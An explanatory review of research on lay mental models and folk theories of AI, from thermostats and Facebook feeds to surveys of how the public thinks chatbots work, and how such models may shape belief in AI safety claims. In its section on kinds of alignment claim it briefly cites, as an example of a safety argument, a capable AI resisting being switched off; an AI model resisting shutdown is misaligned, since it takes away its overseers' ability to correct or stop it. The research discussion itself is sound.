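# Lay mental models of AI and how they affect belief in claims about AI safety

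## What are mental models of AI, and what is an alignment claim?

A mental model is a person's internal representation of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. People form mental models of cars, banks, diseases and computers, mostly without instruction. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into everyday use, people have also formed mental models of artificial intelligence (AI). One person thinks of a chatbot as a program following written rules, another as a kind of search engine, and another as a mind with purposes of its own. Psychologists, anthropologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study these models because they affect how people use machines.

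People's mental models of AI may also affect which claims about it they believe. Developers, scientists and critics regularly tell the public that AI systems are safe or dangerous, or that researchers have found out why a model behaves as it does. These are alignment claims, meaning statements about whether an AI system's behaviour matches, or will keep matching, what people intend. Few studies have measured both mental models and belief in alignment claims in the same people.

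### Mental models and folk theories

*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea of a mental model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so the results can guide what to do next. Such a model can give right answers without resembling what it represents. Craik's example of a model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

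The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later made mental models the basis of a theory of reasoning. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) argues that people reason by imagining possibilities that fit what they know, and that they prefer to imagine just one. In one experiment, participants learned that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine, which does not follow. When the experimenters replaced "wine-drinkers" with "Italians", hardly anyone concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians, although the logic is the same. Participants looked for a counterexample only when their first conclusion was preposterous. Perhaps people's mental models of AI similarly affect which claims they examine closely, but this experiment did not test that.

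*Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, describes people thinking aloud while using pocket calculators. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, whether or not the calculator needed it. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that they have trouble "running" a model in their heads. Mental models have to work, but they need not be accurate.

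Norman also introduced useful notation, in which *t* is the system, C(*t*) is an expert's description of it, and M(*t*) is the user's mental model. A researcher's description of the user's model is then C(M(*t*)), a model of a model. For example, a researcher who reads an interview and files it under "thinks ChatGPT is a search engine" has produced a C(M(*t*)). The person's M(*t*) may be vaguer or richer than that label, or inconsistent.

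A folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation of a system. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls such explanations "folk" because a social group shares them and learns them from experience and conversation, and "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to similar cases, enable predictions and guide behaviour. The term overlaps with "mental model", and some researchers use the two almost interchangeably. The difference that matters here is scope. A folk theory can include beliefs about the motives of a system's builders, such as the belief that a platform's goals conflict with the user's own (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026, *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*). "The company tuned it to keep me talking" is a folk theory about a chatbot, and it could easily affect how someone interprets the company's safety announcements.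 It is not much of a mental model, because it gives only a vague idea of how the chatbot will answer a particular question.

Researchers also tend to study folk theories and mental models differently. They usually collect folk theories in interviews, without asking whether the theories are correct, and often score mental models by the predictions people make. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 participants a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants predicted well, even for algorithms built on large language models, when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would have. When any of those conditions failed, they did little better than chance. So a person can accurately predict what a machine will do while knowing nothing about how it works inside,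 and that ability is of limited use for judging claims about its inner workings.

### A worked example: the thermostat

Kempton studied home heating thermostats. He interviewed Michigan residents, twelve of them in detail about comfort and thermostats, and compared their answers with thermostat settings recorded automatically every hour in New Jersey townhouses.

He found two folk theories. People who hold the feedback theory think that the dial sets a target temperature, and that the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so turning the dial past the desired temperature does not heat the room faster. People who hold the valve theory think that the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers favor the feedback theory.

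A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the fullest account of the valve theory. He compared the dial to a car's accelerator. In a cold house, he might turn it up high for a while and then turn it down again. He also thought that occupants had to keep the temperature steady themselves by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Anyone who believes that has a reason to keep adjusting the dial. In one of the New Jersey houses, someone adjusted it at least hourly whenever the occupants were likely to be awake. In another, the setting changed around waking, mealtimes and bedtime, and sometimes stayed the same for days, as one would expect from people who think they are setting a target temperature.

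The link from theory to behaviour is weaker than this suggests. Kempton had no interviews with the New Jersey households, and he concedes that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same frequent changes in the settings. Behaviour also doesn't always reveal the theory behind it. Bill thought it sinful to turn the dial up high just to get warm faster, so he sometimes set it to the temperature he would eventually want and put up with the cold until then, as someone with the feedback theory would. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* adds twelve months of records from 47 flats, in which about a quarter of households barely touched the controls, as they might if they held the feedback theory or had no theory at all.

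From his own interviews and two other small studies, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The theory is wrong, but it stays common mostly because it is a good practical guide. It implies that a house needs a higher setting in colder weather, which is true in many houses because draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms. It implies that a high setting warms a person up faster, which is also true in a sense. When the air reaches the target temperature, clothes, walls and furniture are still cold, so someone coming in from outside feels comfortable sooner if the air overshoots. It also implies, correctly, that higher settings burn more fuel, though the actual reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One informant's husband, reasoning from the correct feedback theory, wrongly concluded that turning the heat down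 at night saves nothing because the furnace has to reheat everything in the morning. The valve theory's drawbacks, chiefly a lot of needless fiddling and some wasted fuel when people forget to turn the dial back down, are easy to overlook.

It also resists correction. Bill had noticed that his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, and when questioned he decided that their thermostat must be unusually sophisticated. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people complained to Kempton that they had repeatedly failed to convince a spouse that turning up the dial does not heat the house faster. Kempton thought they failed because they were passing on a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory, one that already worked for the spouse and that the spouse was unaware of holding. Trying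 to correct the public's idea of chatbots with one well-chosen fact may fail for the same reason.

Bill also called himself "ignorant" about thermostats while explaining his theory of them in detail. A survey in which people only rated their own understanding of thermostats would have missed that theory.

### Three stances and five pictures

A Michigan farmer who understood the feedback theory still talked about his thermostat as if someone were inside it, saying "she'll kick off automatically". Kempton interpreted remarks like this as a metaphor of a little person working a switch.

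The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from materials and the laws of physics. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing does what it was built to do, so the thermostat will turn on the furnace when the room falls below the set temperature. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would be sensible given those. The intentional stance is a figure of speech for a thermostat but the practical choice for a chess computer, because hardly anyone could work out the next move from the circuits, while any decent player can predict that the machine will try not to lose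 its queen.

A person can use the intentional stance without believing that the machine has an inner life. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes treating AI like a person as a coping strategy in which people faced with an opaque system fall back on the most familiar comparison they have. A user who says that ChatGPT "wants" to please may be predicting its next answer or may mean the word literally, and we can't tell which from the remark alone.

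Lay beliefs about AI sort roughly into five pictures:

- In the rule picture, an AI does what programmers explicitly wrote down for it to do.
- In the lookup picture, an AI finds stored answers, as a search engine or database does.
- In the prediction picture, an AI produces text by predicting what comes next from patterns it has learned.
- In the intentional picture, an AI has goals, intentions or feelings, and these explain what it does.
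- In the black-box picture, nobody, including the makers, can say why an AI does what it does.

The same person may hold several mental models of AI. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on intuitive theories notes that people can hold contradictory theories, often without noticing, because each is useful for different problems. For example, many people believe both that every species has a fixed essence and that species evolve by natural selection, which requires variation among their members.

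### How developers build a chatbot

Judging the five pictures takes some knowledge of how chatbots work, which Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A chatbot is built around a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on a vast body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training software keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the average penalty. The resulting model approximates how language tends to continue in a given context and is, Lin stresses, "not a table of canned completions".

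Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on human judgements about which responses are better. This steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful, harmless or honest. The extra training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the common idea that it adds a removable safety filter to a neutral core. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, although a company may save conversations to train later models.

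The public uses a product built around the model. The company adds standing instructions, safety filters and often a search tool or a separate memory. The product's software combines the user's message and any other relevant text into one input. The model returns probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The software can also treat some of the model's output as commands, such as a database query, and feed the results back in, which lets the chatbot work through a task in a loop.

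### What each picture gets right

The idea that AI follows rules written by people fits older rule-based systems well, since they follow their designers' guidelines. It fits chatbots only in part, because people write their standing instructions and some of their filters, but no programmer wrote the weights of the underlying model.

The lookup picture is accurate when a chatbot searches the web or a set of documents, and models do reproduce some of their training text word for word. Institutions help sustain this picture. Lin examined the AI policies of three academic publishers and found that two, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, warn that models may copy chunks of existing text. Lin objects that this wording reinforces a "lookup-table picture" and distracts from more common faults such as uncredited paraphrase.

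Of the five, the prediction picture is closest to a textbook description, which makes it harder to see where it goes too far. A language model does produce every answer by predicting next tokens, but Lin lists "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions because the way a model was first trained does not determine what the finished system can do after further training and with tools attached. Experts make this mistake too, and Lin uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, regardless of who uses it.

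Preference training and task loops make the intentional picture partly accurate. For example, a chatbot that keeps trying different searches until it finds a document is easy to predict if we treat it as pursuing a goal. Lin accepts that chatbots have this competence but warns against inferring from it that they have beliefs, desires or moral standing. Philosophers still disagree about whether that inference is justified.

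The black-box picture of AI is partly right. In-Mind reports that even the engineers who built a system often cannot explain why it made a particular decision. But they do know how they trained it, on what data and with what instructions, so it is wrong to conclude that nobody knows anything about how it works.

### Three kinds of alignment claim

Alignment claims come in three kinds: safety arguments, interpretability explanations and lab assurances. A safety argument is an argument that advanced AI could cause serious harm or escape human control, such as "A sufficiently capable AI would resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task if it is off." An interpretability explanation is an account of a model's behaviour based on what happens inside it, such as "The model refused because an internal signal for dangerous chemistry became active." A lab assurance is a developer's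 statement that its system is safe, tested or well behaved, such as "We tested this model for deception before release and found no cause for concern."

Using a chatbot gives people little evidence for checking such claims. Bill could hold his hand to the heating vent, but a chatbot user cannot see the internal signal or the company's test results, and the machine in the safety argument may not exist yet. People therefore probably rely on their existing picture of AI, or on their opinion of the speaker, more than they would with a household device, though this is an inference.

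### Accepting a claim

Accepting a claim means treating it as true. Researchers often measure something related instead, and others then cite the result as evidence about belief.

Understanding is the easiest to separate from belief, since a person can restate a safety argument accurately and still think it is wrong. Trust is an attitude towards a source or a system. It can lead someone to accept a lab's assurance about safety without understanding it, and distrust can lead someone to reject an assurance that is true.

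Reliance means acting on an AI's output, and psychologists can measure it by how far people move toward the advice they receive. If a person estimates a quantity at 100, sees a chatbot's advice of 200 and settles on 160, they have moved 60% of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.6. In an experiment described in In-Mind, participants made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT, and they gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one. This is good evidence about how people use advice, but it doesn't show that they came to believe anything about whether ChatGPT is safe. Many people could use a chatbot every day and still expect the technology to turn out badly.

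Support for a policy is even less closely tied to belief in an alignment claim. A voter may want the law to require safety tests because they worry about fraud or jobs, yet think talk of AI escaping human control is nonsense. Another may accept the whole safety argument but oppose the law because it seems unlikely to work. A researcher who polled them only about the law would wrongly count the first voter as worried about AI escaping control and the second as unconcerned.

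## What did people believe about algorithms before chatbots?

Before chatbots, the algorithm most people dealt with every day was the one that ranked their social media feed. By September 2014, about 864 million people a day were looking at Facebook's News Feed, where software chose which of their friends' posts they saw. Facebook said little about how the software worked, so users who noticed it had to guess. Their guesses are useful evidence of how lay people reason about an algorithm that nobody has explained to them.

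### Users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. They asked participants to imagine that a friend had posted a story visible to all her friends, and whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) were certain it would, because they believed the feed contained everything their friends posted. They thought they missed stories because they had scrolled too fast or not visited often enough.

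The researchers then showed each participant two columns built from the participant's own account. One listed everything that friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the other listed only what Facebook had shown. Many of the 25 were astonished. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. One had thought that a friend with family troubles must have deactivated her account. Another said of a friend whose posts Facebook had hidden, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." These people had explained what they saw in terms of their friends because they didn't know that software was selecting the posts.

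People who knew about the filter visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook tells managers how many people each post reached. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed settings knew. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, so simply seeing the algorithm's output for longer did not reveal it. But the direction of cause is uncertain, since someone who already suspects a filter has a reason to look through the settings.

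Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Most (83%) said they had changed how they used Facebook, and 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. The woman who had thought she wasn't close to her friend had stopped using the site. Facebook had left out some posts without telling her, and she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to." Another participant had said in the lab that being on Facebook felt like being a mouse in an experiment, but had accepted this in exchange for a free service. Months later, the same person complained that the rules could change at any time. Both knew that Facebook filtered the feed, but at least at first they disagreed about what the company owed them.

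Estimates of how many users knew about the filter depend on how researchers asked. Rader and Gray (2015), in *Understanding User Beliefs About Algorithmic Curation in the Facebook News Feed*, asked survey respondents whether their feeds showed every post their friends created, and analysed the explanations they wrote. According to IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, a company blog post, 73% felt that some stories were hidden, but only about 20% speculated that an algorithm was responsible. That 73% is nearly double the 37.5% of the Champaign participants who knew about the filter. The two groups may have differed, and asking whether the feed shows "every post" may have led some respondents to suspect that it doesn't. In 2018, 53% of US Facebook users told Pew Research Center that they did not understand why the feed included some posts and not others.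 People can suspect that posts are missing without suspecting software, or know about the software without understanding its choices, so a claim that "most people are unaware of algorithms" could refer to any of these gaps in knowledge.

### Theories about the feed and the company

Eslami and colleagues followed their first paper with *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which describes ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. People mostly favoured theories about engagement, such as likes, comments and clicks. Some participants in the 2015 study were already acting on such theories. One ignored certain people so that their posts would disappear. Others commented on their own posts to push them into more feeds. A few thought the feed held a limited number of stories, so someone new would appear if they unfollowed one person.

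People still usually attribute what they see in their feeds to engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults thought that feeds relied mainly on what they had engaged with, and one complained of seeing many conspiracy posts after liking just one. They are roughly right, since most big platforms rank posts by a mixture of engagement measures.

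Other theories are about the company. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *"Algorithms ruin everything"*, studied the #RIPTwitter protests, in which Twitter users objected to replacing the chronological feed with an algorithmic one. One theory they recorded was that the algorithm would show whatever the platform wanted users to see. Popowski and colleagues point out that a theory like this helps people make sense of a feed after the fact, and perhaps decide whether to leave, but doesn't help them much to predict the next post. It also fits almost anything the company does. Someone who holds it could easily dismiss a reassuring announcement as one more thing the platform wants users to see, though this is a guess that DeVito and colleagues didn't test. People bring similar suspicions to chatbots. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found that participants readily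 spotted manipulative replies when they sensed a commercial agenda.

Bucher (2016) introduced the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people think about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be. Bucher was interested in how algorithms make people feel, and argued that people's ideas about the Facebook algorithm help to shape it. Users who think that "liking" a post will bring more of the same choose their likes accordingly, and the software uses those likes to rank posts. Rader and Gray made a similar point. In Kempton's thermostat study, by contrast, believing the valve theory did not change how the furnace worked.

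### Hackers, viruses and expert advice

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed ordinary computer users in the United States about the threats they thought they faced. He described eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers, and found that people used them to decide which expert security advice to follow. This is the closest early precedent for the idea that how people picture a technology affects how they respond to claims about its safety.

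Some people thought of hackers as burglars who break into any computer they can and look for financial information. Others thought hackers go after "big fish", such as rich people and large organisations. Advice to run a firewall makes sense to someone who expects a burglar, but someone who thinks hackers only want big fish can feel reasonable ignoring it, because they assume nobody would bother with an ordinary person's laptop.

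Wash used these models to explain why botnets are so hard to eliminate. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker uses against somebody else. People who rely on the burglar or big-fish model can see why a hacker might want something they have. But they have little reason to expect a hacker who doesn't care about their files and only wants to use their computer, so they may take no steps against that kind of attack.

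*A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Kauer, Günther and colleagues, 2012) repeated Wash's study in Germany and found eleven models, eight of them similar to those Wash had found in the United States.

People do not always need correct mental models to make good decisions. Wash and Rader (2011), in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, argued that technically wrong models sometimes lead people to protect themselves well, and proposed research on how to shape lay models without turning everyone into a security expert. *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), their survey of a large representative sample of US internet users, suggests that vague beliefs may be a bigger problem than wrong ones. People with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say that they took precautions. Both the beliefs and the precautions were self-reported,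 and interest in computers could explain the correlation between them.

This research doesn't directly address who believes alignment claims. Wash studied which advice people follow, which can differ from which advice they believe, since someone may agree that backups are wise and never make one. Hackers are also real people, so nobody has to be persuaded that they have intentions, whereas people might need persuading that an AI does.

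### What each method can miss

Researchers have several ways of finding out what people think a system is doing, and the method they choose affects what they find. In *The Algorithm and the User*, a panel of researchers who study folk theories said that their methods, and how to interpret the results, were still up for debate.

Interviews let people explain their views in their own words, and let the researcher ask what they meant. But some people may invent a theory on the spot because the researcher asked for one, and people can only report what they have noticed. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for example, participants choosing posts from Reddit's r/popular feed rarely mentioned a post's rank as a reason, although it strongly influenced their choices.

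Drawing a chatbot makes people be specific about how they think it works. Someone who says that it "gets the answer from the internet" has to decide what the parts are and which way the arrows go. But almost anyone can sketch a database with an arrow coming out of it, whereas a probability or a company's motive is hard to draw. A set of drawings could therefore make the belief that chatbots look up their answers seem more common than it is.

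Free metaphors, in which people complete a sentence such as "An algorithm is like a...", are quick enough to collect from thousands of respondents, but they are ambiguous. A person who answers "a librarian" may mean that the system fetches stored items or that it is patient and helpful, and the researcher may misinterpret the answer.

Forced-choice questions produce percentages that researchers can compare between countries and years. But a respondent who has never thought about whether anyone filters the feed may tick "filtered" because the question suggests it and it sounds likely, and a respondent with two theories has to pick one.

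A prediction test avoids much of this. People see what a system does and then predict what it will do next, so researchers can measure whether their mental models work. The test alone can't identify which model a person used, so someone with a false theory may still score well.

### When people can predict an algorithm

Popowski and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 feed algorithms, using political posts from Twitter. They combined the prediction test with open questions about what participants thought the algorithm was doing. Participants practised with feedback before the real test, on which guessing would have scored 50%.

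Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions:

- It is *available* if the idea behind it comes readily to mind. People looking at a feed think of likes, but hardly anyone thinks of the proportion of punctuation marks that are commas.
- It is *compact* if people can treat it as one idea. Ranking by writing quality is compact, even when a large language model does the rating. Ranking some posts by good writing and others by bad writing, depending on how many likes they have, is not.
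- It is *aligned* if it applies the idea as the person would. Ranking by likes is aligned, but it stops being so if the experimenters add random noise to the counts. This sense of "aligned" concerns agreement about a concept, such as which posts are toxic, and is separate from the question of whether an AI does what people intend.

Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20. Even on the hardest of the five, their average was higher (79.6%) than on the easiest of the 20 (61.6%).

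The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition, each pair of conditions and all three together change the odds of a correct answer. Meeting only two of the conditions hardly helped people, and only the term for all three together was statistically significant. Its coefficient was 1.826, so meeting all three conditions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about six (*e*^1.826 ≈ 6.2), beyond any effect the conditions had singly or in pairs.

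This evidence is strong for the algorithms in the experiment but weaker for the ones people encounter in daily life. Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and some of those that failed were contrived, such as one that favoured posts with many odd digits in their engagement counts. They did not test personalised feeds or feeds that change over time. They expect people to predict many real feeds less well, because those feeds combine so many different signals.

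Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm completely or nearly correctly, and 125 of those had seen one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Many participants relied on ideas they already had. Among those whose algorithm had nothing to do with engagement, 44% thought that engagement mattered.

More than 50 participants said that when practice questions proved their simple theory wrong, they added more factors to it, much as Bill had decided that his parents' thermostat must be unusually sophisticated. One came to think that the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, dates and whether a post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't say how these combined. A theory like that is hard to use, and it is hard to disprove because some combination of the factors will fit nearly any result.

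A few participants predicted the rankings very well with false theories. One woman, who saw posts ranked by a formula involving likes, retweets and views, put the shorter post on top and got 87% right. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns scored almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. Participants who saw the ranking by likes often credited replies, retweets or views instead, but this made little difference to their scores because all four gave the same answers in that set of posts. Overall, 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm, but people whose theories were completely wrong averaged 55%.

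A false theory predicts well when the factor it is based on happens to correlate with the real cause. Someone who has only seen the two together can't tell which one matters, and would presumably make wrong predictions about a new set of posts in which short posts ranked low. Chatbot users may be in a similar position. A person whose picture of a chatbot has worked for months of recipes and emails has good evidence that it predicts answers on those topics, but much less evidence of how the system would behave in unfamiliar situations, which are often what safety arguments and lab assurances are about.

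## How do people think chatbots work?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They weighted the answers to match the adult population and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight's analysis focused on attitudes, but the institute also published the full dataset. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) used that dataset to examine what respondents believed about the technology itself.

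Nearly all of them knew what a chatbot is for. Given four options, 86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, and very few chose video games, robots or spreadsheets. They were much more divided about what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt:

- 45% said that it is "looking up the exact answer in a database".
- 28% said that it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".
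- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a human in the background writes each answer.

Searchlight also asked how AI systems learn to write. 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote rules for them, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents leaned towards programmers' rules, and Gen Z respondents were the most likely to say that the systems read text.

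The blog post counts the 72% of the sample who did not choose word prediction as wrong about how AI answers, which is too harsh on some of them. Some of the 28% who did choose it were probably guessing. If everyone had picked one of the four options at random, about 25% would have chosen prediction, and 28% is within the margin of error of that. People who don't know an answer rarely pick quite at random, though, and hardly anyone chose the option that a hidden human writes the answers.

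Some of the 72% were partly right, because many chatbots do consult databases. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to online genetics databases. Because it can look things up, it scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The 23% who thought that people typed in answers also had a point, because developers train models on example answers, many of which people wrote.

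### Why so many people choose the database

People mostly use chatbots for things they used to do with a search engine. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of Americans had used AI to look up the answer to a question, more than for any other task listed, and only 20% had used it to write an email. Search engines now include AI too, and according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Someone who mainly uses AI by typing in a question and getting a fact back has little reason to picture anything other than a lookup. That is a plausible explanation for the 45%, though neither YouGov nor Pew tested it.

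Some programmers also think that chatbots work from a database. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research, including several studies that found this belief. In one, information retrieval was the most common mental model among students, many of whom expected the chatbot to match keywords. In another, programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches, although the logs showed that it had no web search at the time.

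O'Brien and colleagues also read 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public archive of chats with OpenAI's models. The version these users had could not open web pages or run code, yet some of them gave it web addresses or expected it to run their programs. The researchers call these *potential* misconceptions, because a person who pastes a link into a chatbot may believe it can read the page or may just want to see what happens.

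The blog post on the Searchlight data argues that the lookup picture leads people to trust chatbots too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. In one anecdote that supports this, one of O'Brien's co-authors met a colleague who believed that uploading a data file would stop a chatbot from hallucinating (stating made-up things as fact) about the data. Only 51% of Searchlight's respondents knew what the term meant, while 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

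But the post does not compare people who chose the database with people who chose prediction on trust or knowledge of hallucinations. Searchlight asked the same people all the questions, so anyone with the dataset could make that comparison. The result isn't obvious in advance. One person may trust a database because they imagine experts filled it, and another may distrust it because they imagine anyone could have.

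### Confidence and knowledge

People who use AI a lot seem to understand it hardly any better than people who don't. Among the regular users in Searchlight's sample, 27% chose prediction and 44% chose the database, nearly the same as in the whole sample. They were slightly less likely than non-users to know about hallucinations (49% against 52%). YouGov (2026) found a somewhat larger gap on vocabulary, with 41% of daily users correctly identifying the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model) compared with 34% of the public, though recognizing the term doesn't require knowing what an LLM does.

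Most regular users feel that they understand AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives results from the National AI Opinion Monitor, which surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of all respondents, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Among daily users, 82% said so. All respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48% for the whole sample and 49% for daily users.

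Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI appears to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. The comparison is consistent with her conclusion, but it covers different people at one point in time. People who are already comfortable with technology may be more likely to start using AI.

A score of 48% sounds like the result of tossing a coin. Whether it is depends on whether respondents could answer "not sure". Suppose that a respondent knows a share *k* of the answers, ticks "not sure" for a share *u*, and tosses a coin for the rest. The expected score is then

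*k* + (1 − *k* − *u*)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.48 gives *k* = *u* − 0.04. Without a "not sure" option, *u* is zero and *k* is slightly below zero, which would mean that the public knows nothing or that its false beliefs cancel out what it does know. If people ticked "not sure" for a quarter of the statements, the same 48% would mean that they knew about a fifth of the answers.

Respondents probably had a "not sure" option. Schumann, writing for the university about the monitor's late-2024 wave, describes eight statements that respondents could mark as accurate, inaccurate or "not sure". The university's account of the 2026 wave mentions only accurate and inaccurate, so the researchers may have changed the format when they lengthened the list. If they kept the "not sure" option, the daily users' score is less impressive than it looks. Confident people would presumably choose "not sure"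 less often and guess more, and by the formula above, a lower *u* at nearly the same score means a lower *k*.

People could also do well on the late-2024 test by rejecting every statement. Five of the eight statements were false, so a person who marked them all as inaccurate would have got five right, enough for the researchers' "high knowledge" group. Only 23% of respondents reached that group, and some of them may disbelieve whatever they hear about AI. This makes it harder to use such scores to find out whether knowledge makes people more sceptical, because the test partly measures scepticism itself.

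### What people say in their own words

Open-ended questions give a different view of the public. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Only 3% mentioned search engines. The 29% who named chatbots could hold any of the five pictures of how a chatbot works, because the question asked only for an example of AI.

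Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, came closer by asking for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They recruited 12,933 Americans over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants completed the phrase "AI is like..." and gave a reason, after being told that accuracy didn't matter. The researchers removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, and the final set had 11,790. Software grouped most of these into 50 clusters by meaning, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

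The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at only 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Others included a library, a genie, a mirror, a child, a friend and a god. The least common of the 20, a thief, came from 57 people.

The mix changed over the period. Comparisons to a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, while comparisons to a computer or a search engine became less so. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. To measure this, they had a language model work out which pronoun best suited the AI in each sentence, and calculated

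log [P(he or she) / P(it)].

A score above zero counted as human-like. "AI is a teacher" counts because "he is a teacher" is a far more likely sentence than "it is a teacher", but the person who wrote it may only have meant that AI explains things well. The increase therefore shows that people compared AI to humans more often, not necessarily that more of them thought AI had a mind.

Cheng and colleagues scored warmth and competence by how close each metaphor's wording was to lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Average warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. Some individual scores are odd. "It grinds my gears" counted as warm, and a comparison to a friend who can't get up and leave counted as cold. Such errors may cancel out over thousands of answers, but the scores aren't reliable enough to show what a particular person thinks.

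### Metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphors, participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6%. For willingness to use AI, the same additions raised the total from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it much less.

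This is the largest study to measure something like mental models and trust in the same people, but the metaphors themselves explained rather little. The warmth and competence scores explained more, but they are hard to separate from trust. "A wise old friend who gives helpful advice" partly describes how AI works and partly praises it, and someone who already trusts AI will pick a kinder metaphor. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that answering the metaphor question first may also have influenced people's later answers, and they make no claim about cause.

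*Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national surveys in the United States, one asking workers to define AI in the workplace and the other asking the general public to define it in everyday life. Greater trust in AI predicted more positive definitions. Cheng and colleagues instead used people's descriptions to predict trust. Both analyses can rest on the same correlation, so neither shows whether the trust or the description came first.

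In Cheng's sample, women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, but trusted it less. Participants of colour used more human-like metaphors, such as "genie" and "god", than white participants did, and trusted AI more. White participants more often compared AI to a search engine. Seeing AI as human-like is therefore unlikely to have one simple effect on trust.

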